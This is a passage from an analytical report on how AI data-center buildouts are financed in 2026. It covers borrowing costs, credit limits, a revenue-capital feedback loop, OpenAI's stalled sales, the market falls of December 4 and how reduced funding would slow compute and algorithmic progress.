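| 6% | $8.2 billion | 930 megawatts |
| 10% | $9.3 billion | 820 megawatts |
| 17% | $11.3 billion | 670 megawatts |

The 6% rate is at the low end of the 6–8% range that Michael Hartnett of Bank of America gives for hyperscaler bonds, according to Asianet Newsable's *META, AMZN, ORCL, GOOGL In Focus*. The 17% rate is close to the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

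A company that pays 17% for capital instead of 6% can afford a site 28% smaller for the same yearly payment. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that sets a developer back by only about ten weeks. The effect is modest because chips wear out quickly, so most of the yearly payment goes to repaying the principal. Even with interest-free financing, the payment would be $6.7 billion a year.

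How much lenders will supply can matter much more than the rate they charge. CoreWeave's secured loans cover 70–100% of the spending they finance. If a 7.25% loan covers 90% of the $40 billion site and money at 17.5% covers the rest, the average cost is 8.3% and the yearly charge is $8.8 billion. If the loan covers only 70%, the yearly charge rises by 6%, to $9.4 billion, but the company must find $12 billion elsewhere instead of $4 billion. A company that could find only $4 billion could then build only a third of the site.

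CoreWeave is filling this gap with customer prepayments and deposits, and it expects to receive about $9 billion of them within three months. It plans to raise less than $5 billion at the parent company through 2027 and will sell no more unsecured bonds at current yields in that period, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). When the customer is an AI developer, the deposit may come from the developer's investors.

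### Other ceilings on borrowing

#### Credit ratings

Rating agencies measure a company's leverage, the ratio of its debt to its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). On October 30 S&P warned that it might lower Meta's AA- rating, according to CNA's *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative'* (2026). Meta's leverage was 0.1 in 2025, and S&P thinks it could pass 1.0, the limit for that rating, as early as 2027. The increase so far comes mainly from leased data centers, so leasing doesn't avoid the limit.

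S&P forecasts that Meta's free cash flow will be −$39 billion in 2026 and −$71 billion in 2027. Meta disputes S&P's doubts about its income from AI and plans to sell $97.5 billion of shares, enough to cover almost 90% of those two deficits without new debt.

Meta would still be a strong borrower after a one-step downgrade. Oracle has less room because its BBB- rating is the lowest investment grade, and another cut would shut out investors who are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that Oracle promised on October 28 to raise no more than $20 billion of further financing for AI through its fiscal year 2030. Oracle raised the full amount in November.

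#### Limits on a single borrower

Lenders also limit how much they lend to any one borrower, even a financially sound one. US rules generally keep a national bank's unsecured lending to one customer within 15% of the bank's capital. Bond funds and insurers set their own limits. A $50 billion fund with a 2% limit per issuer can hold at most $1 billion of Amazon's bonds, even if Amazon offers a higher interest rate.

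Lenders rarely publish how close they are to these limits, so the evidence is indirect. ICICI expects the five hyperscalers to make up more than 5% of the main index of US investment-grade bonds by the end of 2026. Borrowing abroad gives companies access to lenders that are still below their limits. Of the bonds sold this year, 36% of Amazon's and 44% of Alphabet's are in foreign currencies. Borrowing through separate legal entities can have the same effect, because a fund may count Amazon and Black Pearl as two borrowers although Amazon's payments support both.

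#### The size of the market

US companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, 29.8% more than a year earlier, according to Brill. Estimates cited by ICICI suggest that AI accounts for nearly a third of the net increase in investment-grade debt.

Investors have bought more hyperscaler bonds than analysts expected. In March, Bank of America forecast $175 billion of these bonds for the year, according to RTTNews' *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast* (2026). By the end of November, the companies had sold 59% more than the forecast. A $54 billion sale by Amazon in several currencies drew about $126 billion of orders in the United States alone. A rise of only 15 basis points for the four strongest companies, despite the extra supply, suggests that they have not yet reached the market's limit.

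#### Competition with governments

ICICI argues that AI companies are competing with the US government for long-term lenders. It compares about $500 billion of AI debt in 2026 with the $424 billion the Treasury borrowed in 20- to 30-year bonds in 2025, net of repayments. But $500 billion is close to ICICI's estimate of all AI borrowing, and ICICI classes only 23% of hyperscalers' bonds as very long-term. If that share held for all AI debt, about $115 billion would be very long-term, roughly a quarter of the Treasury's figure.

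Government borrowing affects AI companies mainly through interest rates. Mint reports that next year's US deficit may pass $2 trillion and that investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December for the second time this year. JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon also names military spending as a source of pressure, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Hyperscaler Spending Hitting $1 Trillion Next Year* (2026).

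Ten-year government bonds yield about 5%, and the average investment-grade company pays less than one percentage point more. The government's rate therefore makes up over 80% of what such a company pays, and that rate has little to do with doubts about AI. An extra percentage point of interest on the hyperscalers' $279 billion of new bonds would cost $2.8 billion a year. The four largest generated $175.5 billion of operating cash flow in a single quarter. If all of CoreWeave's $47 billion of debt had floating rates, an extra point would cost it $470 million a year, more than half of its annualized operating income.

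### Ample room or a binding limit

Brill's figures support the view that the largest companies have room to borrow. Since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion and their annual EBITDA by $323 billion. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts, "We can fund this plan." Alphabet's cash and securities alone exceed the $200 billion deficit that Brill expects for all the hyperscalers in 2027.

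EBITDA makes companies that own many chips look more profitable than they are, because it leaves out the cost of replacing the chips. Brill also says that his figures for bond sales leave out significant borrowing through separate companies. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, thinks the worries are overblown because revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI shows that people will pay for AI. That argument is stronger for Anthropic, whose revenue covers its compute bill, than for OpenAI, which still needs investors' money to pay its suppliers.

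Credit already limits financially weaker companies. Oracle has capped its fundraising, and CoreWeave has stopped selling unsecured bonds. These companies build much of the capacity that frontier developers rent, so credit can limit a developer even if it borrows nothing itself. Google and Broadcom have eased this limit for Anthropic by guaranteeing payments with their own credit.

Lawrence Gillum of the brokerage LPL Financial, quoted by Mint, expects a slowdown in spending to help the bonds of strong hyperscalers, because these companies would need to sell fewer of them. He expects heavily indebted AI companies to suffer the first losses.

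How long the strongest companies can keep borrowing cheaply depends on how fast their operating cash flow grows. ICICI expects the five hyperscalers to spend $1.18 trillion in 2028. If their operating cash flow grew by 30% that year, the annual rate Brill cites for EBITDA, they would have about $150 billion left over. If it grew by 10.4%, as it did at the four largest over the past year, they would be about $50 billion short. With 10.4% growth and the $1.4 trillion of spending Goldman Sachs forecasts for that year, they would be $265 billion short.

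## Whether the loop sustains itself, and how it reverses

When operating cash flow does not cover the cost of new data centers, investors who expect more revenue later have to supply the difference. How long they keep doing so depends partly on the loop gain, the percentage rise in spending that an initial 1% rise produces after one pass through the loop.

The loop's gain is the product of the responses at each step. Suppose 1% more spending on compute brings a developer 0.6% more revenue, and 1% more revenue brings it 1.2% more capital. The gain is then 0.6 × 1.2, or 0.72, so a 10% rise in spending leads to further rises of 7.2%, 5.2%, 3.7% and so on. The rises shrink toward zero and, ignoring compounding, total about 36%, including the first 10%.

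If investors extrapolate from recent growth, 1% more revenue might bring 1.8% more capital. If 1% more capital then brings 0.6% more revenue, each rise in revenue is 1.08 times the one before, so a 10% rise leads to further rises of 10.8%, 11.7% and 12.6%. Spending grows until chips or electricity run short or lenders stop lending. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either response.

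For a gain below one, the total effect is

total rise = initial rise ÷ (1 − gain)

| Loop gain | Total effect of a 10% rise |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.72 | 36% |
| 0.90 | 100% |
| 1.08 | Grows until a limit binds |

The effect is very sensitive to investors' mood when the gain is close to one. In the example, increasing their response from 1.2 to 1.5 raises the gain to 0.90 and nearly triples the total.

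Spending can grow fast even when the gain is below one, because cheaper chips, better algorithms and new customers also raise it from outside the loop. If these outside causes add p% a year, spending growth settles at p ÷ (1 − gain) percent a year. The recent 70% yearly rise in spending on AI chips could therefore come from a gain of 0.72 with outside causes adding 20% a year, or from a gain of 0.30 with outside causes adding 49%. If investors became half as responsive, halving the gain, growth would fall to 31% in the first case but only to 58% in the second.

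### An economic condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for a self-sustaining loop with elasticities. The elasticity ε(X,Z) is the percentage change in X that a 1% change in Z causes. One of their loops runs through the economy: more capable AI raises output, output pays for compute and produces data, and both make the AI more capable. This loop can drive an acceleration without help if

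ε(Y,C) × (ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)) > 1

C is AI capability, T is training compute, D is data, and Y is economic output or a single developer's revenue. The condition assumes that 1% more output pays for 1% more new compute and data each year.

The threshold is one because the compute stock's growth rate holds steady only if additions grow in proportion to the stock. If the left side is 0.6, ten times as much compute brings in about four times the revenue. The developer then adds compute four times as fast to a stock ten times as large, so the stock's growth rate falls by 60%. If the left side is 1.08, revenue rises twelvefold and the growth rate rises by 20%.

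Cunningham and colleagues quantify only a different loop, in which AI improves the algorithms used to train the next AI. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In their calibration, this software loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

One estimate puts the actual gain in engineering speed at about 9% for each point a model's score rises. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineering speed was still close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The engineers probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure lower, but the effect has also been growing. OpenAI said in July 2026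 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

The loops' contributions add together, so their sum can reach 1 even if neither does alone. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, the software loop contributes about 0.56. The economic loop, together with the extra research compute bought with revenue, would have to contribute the other 0.44.

#### A rough figure for the economic loop

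Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop uncalibrated, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. A crude calculation from their estimate that ε(C,T) is about 6.5, leaving out data, suggests that each point on the index would have to bring 15% more revenue for the economic loop to sustain itself, or about 7% more to supply the missing 0.44.

If Anthropic's 14-fold rise in revenue over a year corresponds to the 16-point gain, its revenue grew about 16% per point. Revenue at AI developers in general has roughly tripled each year, or 7% per point if the 16 points took a year and 10% if they took 18 months. Taken at face value, these figures put the combined loops at or above the threshold.

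These estimates are almost certainly too high. The calculation attributes all the growth to better models, including sales to customers who were only then discovering what older models could do. It also assumes that compute grows in proportion to spending. If memory is so scarce that 1% more spending buys only 0.2% more chips, the economic loop is only a fifth as large.

Better measurement would need more frequent revenue figures from developers and evidence on how much of the value AI creates goes to them. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how a developer's cost of raising money changes when its models improve, because investors fund much of the research based on their expectations.

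The loop is barely visible in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

### OpenAI's stalled sales

In autumn 2026 OpenAI's sales stopped growing and investors offered it less money than it had sought.

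| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 and sales surge. It seeks $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion |
| End of September | Annualized revenue is close to $50 billion |
| By October 9 | AI shares fall as the figure becomes public, because earlier reports had put it at $68 billion |
| October 31 | Reports say OpenAI has cut the round to at most $20 billion, at $1.25 trillion |
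| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 |
| End of November | Annualized revenue is still about $50 billion, almost 20% under plan |
| December 3–4 | The shortfall becomes public and AI shares fall again |

The German article *20 Milliarden Dollar weniger?* (2026) covers the October fall. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by the end of October, after some investors reduced their shares of the round.

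Revenue grew very fast before the stall. OpenAI says its annualized revenue rose 70% in the third quarter, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives 50%, which matches the growth in revenue earned over the whole quarter, while the 70% compares the pace at the end of each quarter.

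#### Reported causes and the order of events

People familiar with the matter blame the reported stall in OpenAI's revenue growth largely on the weak reception of GPT-6.2, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes early testers who disliked the model, including one who preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

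This explanation is incomplete. GPT-6.2 was on sale for only 14 of the 61 days in October and November, so something else kept sales flat in October. Customers may have upgraded in September, when GPT-6 came out, or rivals may have taken some of the growth.

Lower prices are another possible cause. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that software developers pay 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. On one test of professional work, the new model scored higher at less than a third of the cost. If a business paying by use saw the same savings, it would have to run more than three times as many tasks to keep OpenAI's revenue level. Use could therefore be rising while revenue stays flat, though OpenAI has not published figures that would settle this.

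The smaller funding round also came more than two weeks before GPT-6.2. TechCentral.ie, citing the Financial Times, says investors doubted the valuation and found OpenAI's annualized figures ambiguous. The cut came two days after Alphabet's record share price fall, when investors were already questioning the returns on AI spending. Investors in the round may have privately seen weak October sales figures, but no report says so.

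These events give a first hint of how strongly capital responds to revenue, though one round at one company is far too little to estimate the response. OpenAI's revenue was a fifth below plan, and its round was a third smaller than it had sought. In percentage terms, the cut in the round was about 1.7 times the revenue shortfall, close to the 1.8 in the extrapolating example. However, the cut came before the shortfall was public.

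#### How much the smaller round matters

The missing $10 billion is less than a quarter of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expects to use this year. OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at that pace, so the shortfall does not force it to cut its compute now. But the shortfall does damage the expectations that later rounds and the company's stock-market listing depend on. OpenAI has postponed the listing from this year to the first half of 2027.

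OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. If it starts 2027 at an annualized $50 billion, revenue must grow about 12% a month all year to meet the forecast, ending at an annualized pace of about $190 billion. Each further month without growth raises the rate needed afterwards.

Two flat months are weak evidence that growth has ended. From the end of June to the end of November, annualized revenue still grew about 11% a month on average, close to the rate the forecast requires. OpenAI's advertising business has reached $3 billion in annualized revenue. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, cites a source who says the company sees its broader trend as strong.

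By contrast, Anthropic's shares were 45% above their $83 listing price by December 3, after falling below it at one point. At the December 3 price, Anthropic would issue about 31% fewer shares than at the listing price to raise the same amount. If OpenAI's customers move to Claude, total spending on AI does not fall, and the money that pays for compute goes to Anthropic instead.

### The falls of December 4

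Shares in OpenAI's suppliers and backers fell on December 4, the day after the Wall Street Journal published its report. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026) reports the overnight price moves, and *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026) reports those at the close.

| Company | Overnight | At the close | Tie to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −7.1% | −12.2% | Rents it computing capacity |
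| Oracle | −4.7% | −9.4% | About half of the order backlog |
| Microsoft | −1.7% | −3.7% | Owns about a quarter; 11% of revenue |
| Alphabet | −2.5% | −2.2% | Rival |
| Amazon | −1.9% | −1.7% | Supplier, but also Anthropic's |
| Meta | −1.7% | −0.3% | Very little |
| Nvidia | – | −7.8% | Chip supplier |
| Anthropic | – | +4.1% | Rival |

Overnight, investors sold shares in every hyperscaler. By the close, the companies most dependent on OpenAI had lost about twice as much, while Meta had recovered nearly all of its loss. This pattern fits the view that investors were reacting to OpenAI in particular.

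Nvidia's fall had another cause. Semafor reported that the company would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, while US regulators were looking into possible accounting issues. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) links Nvidia's loss to the filing and other AI companies' losses to OpenAI. AMD fell 8.0% and Broadcom 7.8%, about as much as Nvidia, although neither had a late filing. Their shares may have fallen because of OpenAI, fears about the chip industry, or both.

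The general economy explains little of the drop. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost 1.5% even though more of its stocks rose than fell. A weak jobs report had also eased fears of higher interest rates. In Tokyo, SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day.

By then the reversal had affected share prices and funding terms, but there was no sign that it had affected orders. NDTV Profit cautions that OpenAI's shortfall does not itself show that chip demand is weakening.

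### Railways, fiber and chips

In earlier investment booms, shareholders lost most of their money, but much of what they had paid for stayed in use. British railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while the network grew from about 2,400 miles to about 6,000 because companies kept building lines they had already begun.

The telecom boom of the late 1990s followed a similar course. The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing, which had laid fiber-optic cables under the oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 owing $12.4 billion, though its cables went on carrying traffic. The new owners paid $250 million for 61.5% of the company, valuing the whole company at about $400 million.

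The AI buildout would leave less behind than the railway and fiber buildouts did, because track and fiber last for decades and chips last about five years. If construction halted at the end of 2026, only the buildings and power equipment, about a third of what hyperscalers spent this year, would still be in use five years later.

A failed data center's building and grid connection are still valuable. Because grid connections take so long to get, a company that bought such a site with power could install new chips and open long before a competitor starting from an empty field. The buyer would also owe much less on the building than the original owner did.

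### What a fall in funding would do to compute

A fall in funding would take time to affect training runs. Investors can reprice a developer within hours, but the developer has already contracted for most of the capacity it will use over the next year or two. It would first cut back on new contracts, which under the accelerator principle can shrink sharply even while demand grows.

If a developer had to cut spending, most of the cut would come from research, because serving customers brings in revenue and research does not. For example, a developer might spend $50 billion on serving customers and $50 billion on research. If it had to reduce its total by 30%, to $70 billion, and kept serving all its customers, its research spending would fall by 60%, to $20 billion.

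The final training run would not have to shrink immediately. If it took 10% of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, it cost $5 billion. The developer could keep spending that much by cutting its other research from $45 billion to $15 billion. It would then train one model of the planned size with only a third of the usual experiments to guide it, and the damage would appear in the model after that one.

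#### The world's stock of chips

The industry's total stock of chips keeps growing even when spending falls. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock is about 1.7 times the most recent year's sales. The table shows how different levels of spending would change the stock in the first year if a dollar keeps buying 49% more performance each year. It doesn't account for chips wearing out.

| Spending on AI chips next year | Computing power added (this year = 1) | Growth of the stock |
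|---|---|---|
| Up 70%, as recently | 2.5 | 2.5-fold |
| Unchanged | 1.5 | 1.9-fold |
| Down by half | 0.75 | 1.45-fold |
| None | 0 | None |

Halving spending would therefore slow the growth of compute sharply but not reverse it. If training runs grew in line with the stock of compute, they would be about twice as large after two years, compared with 25 times as large if they kept growing fivefold a year.

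The current chip shortage would soften the effect of the first cuts, because other companies would buy any chips that OpenAI no longer ordered. Total compute would stay the same, but different companies would own it. The shortage would help less than it appears to if buyers have inflated their orders.

Falling prices would help any developer that still had money. If its budget fell 30% and chip rents fell 25%, it would lose only 7% of its compute. A developer that had locked in its prices for years would get none of this relief, while a rival with cash and few commitments could expand cheaply.

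### How far better algorithms could replace compute

Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing compute. Researchers often multiply the two into one measure:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

On recent trends, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The table shows two ways this growth rate could change if spending on chips fell by half and training runs grew only as fast as the stock of chips.

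| Case | Training compute per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 3 months |
| Algorithms keep their pace | 1.45-fold | 3-fold | 4.4-fold | 6 months |
| Research slows as much as compute | 1.45-fold | 1.45-fold | 2.1-fold | 11 months |

The last row is possible because algorithmic progress depends on research, which uses compute and staff. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so the two move roughly one for one. If research effort grew only 1.45-fold a year, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to the same rate. Developers could counter this slowdown by shifting compute from training to experiments, or by using AI to do more of the research.

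Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary. Cunningham and colleagues list figures from threefold to tenfold a year, depending on how much of the development process each estimate covers. Halving the money would matter a lot if progress were threefold, but hardly at all if it were tenfold, because effective compute would still grow about 14-fold a year with training compute growing 1.45-fold.

#### Algorithms that need scale

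Multiplying compute by efficiency may be the wrong model, because some of the best methods seem to help only when used with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others that found algorithms for initial training improve about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues write an extreme version of this as

C = min(A, T) × T

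where A is algorithmic efficiency and "min" picks the smaller of A and T. Suppose both start at 100 and compute then stops growing, while algorithmic efficiency triples to 300 and then to 900. Under the usual formula, C = A × T, capability would also triple each year. Under the extreme formula it stays at 10,000, because there is no compute to make use of the better algorithms.

The truth probably lies between the two formulas. Developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected ever more compute. If their budgets were frozen, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit the chips they already own. GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute, which suggests that better methods can make up for a smaller training run. But OpenAI developed GPT-5 while its research budget was growing, so it is poor evidence about progress after a budget cut.

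### The Bank of England's assessment

The Bank of England said in its half-yearly financial stability report on November 26, 2026, that share valuations were "stretched" on some measures and depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits that investors expect from AI (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026).

Other measures are less alarming. CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO* reports that the S&P 500 traded at about 17 times expected earnings on December 3, its lowest valuation since 2023. Both descriptions can be right, because expected earnings already include profits from AI. If those profits do not arrive, shares will have been more expensive than the ratio suggests.

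The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). They had sold $279 billion by the end of November, which is consistent with that estimate. In a fuller version of the Reuters story, Milliken and Seers add that the wider AI sector is borrowing more than most governments, including Britain's.

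The Bank is concerned about how the borrowers are connected as well as how much they owe. It describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

Oracle's contract with OpenAI, worth about $60 billion a year, shows one way the loop could reverse. If OpenAI paid only half, Oracle would receive $30 billion a year less, a shortfall larger than the amount it raised in November to finish financing the project. Another downgrade would then force some of Oracle's bondholders to sell, and weaker AI borrowers would probably have to pay more to borrow as well.

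The Bank found limited evidence of such spreading so far. Worries about AI had pulled major share indices down by about 4–6% over three months, with little effect on other markets. The Bank also went ahead with plans to lower capital requirements for British banks that lend mainly at home, but its deputy governor, Katharine Braddick, said preparing for a turn in sentiment about AI was "a very live part of our supervision". Eight days later, on December 4, South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's fell 2.7%. Both fell more than the S&P 500 because AI companies make up more of their value.
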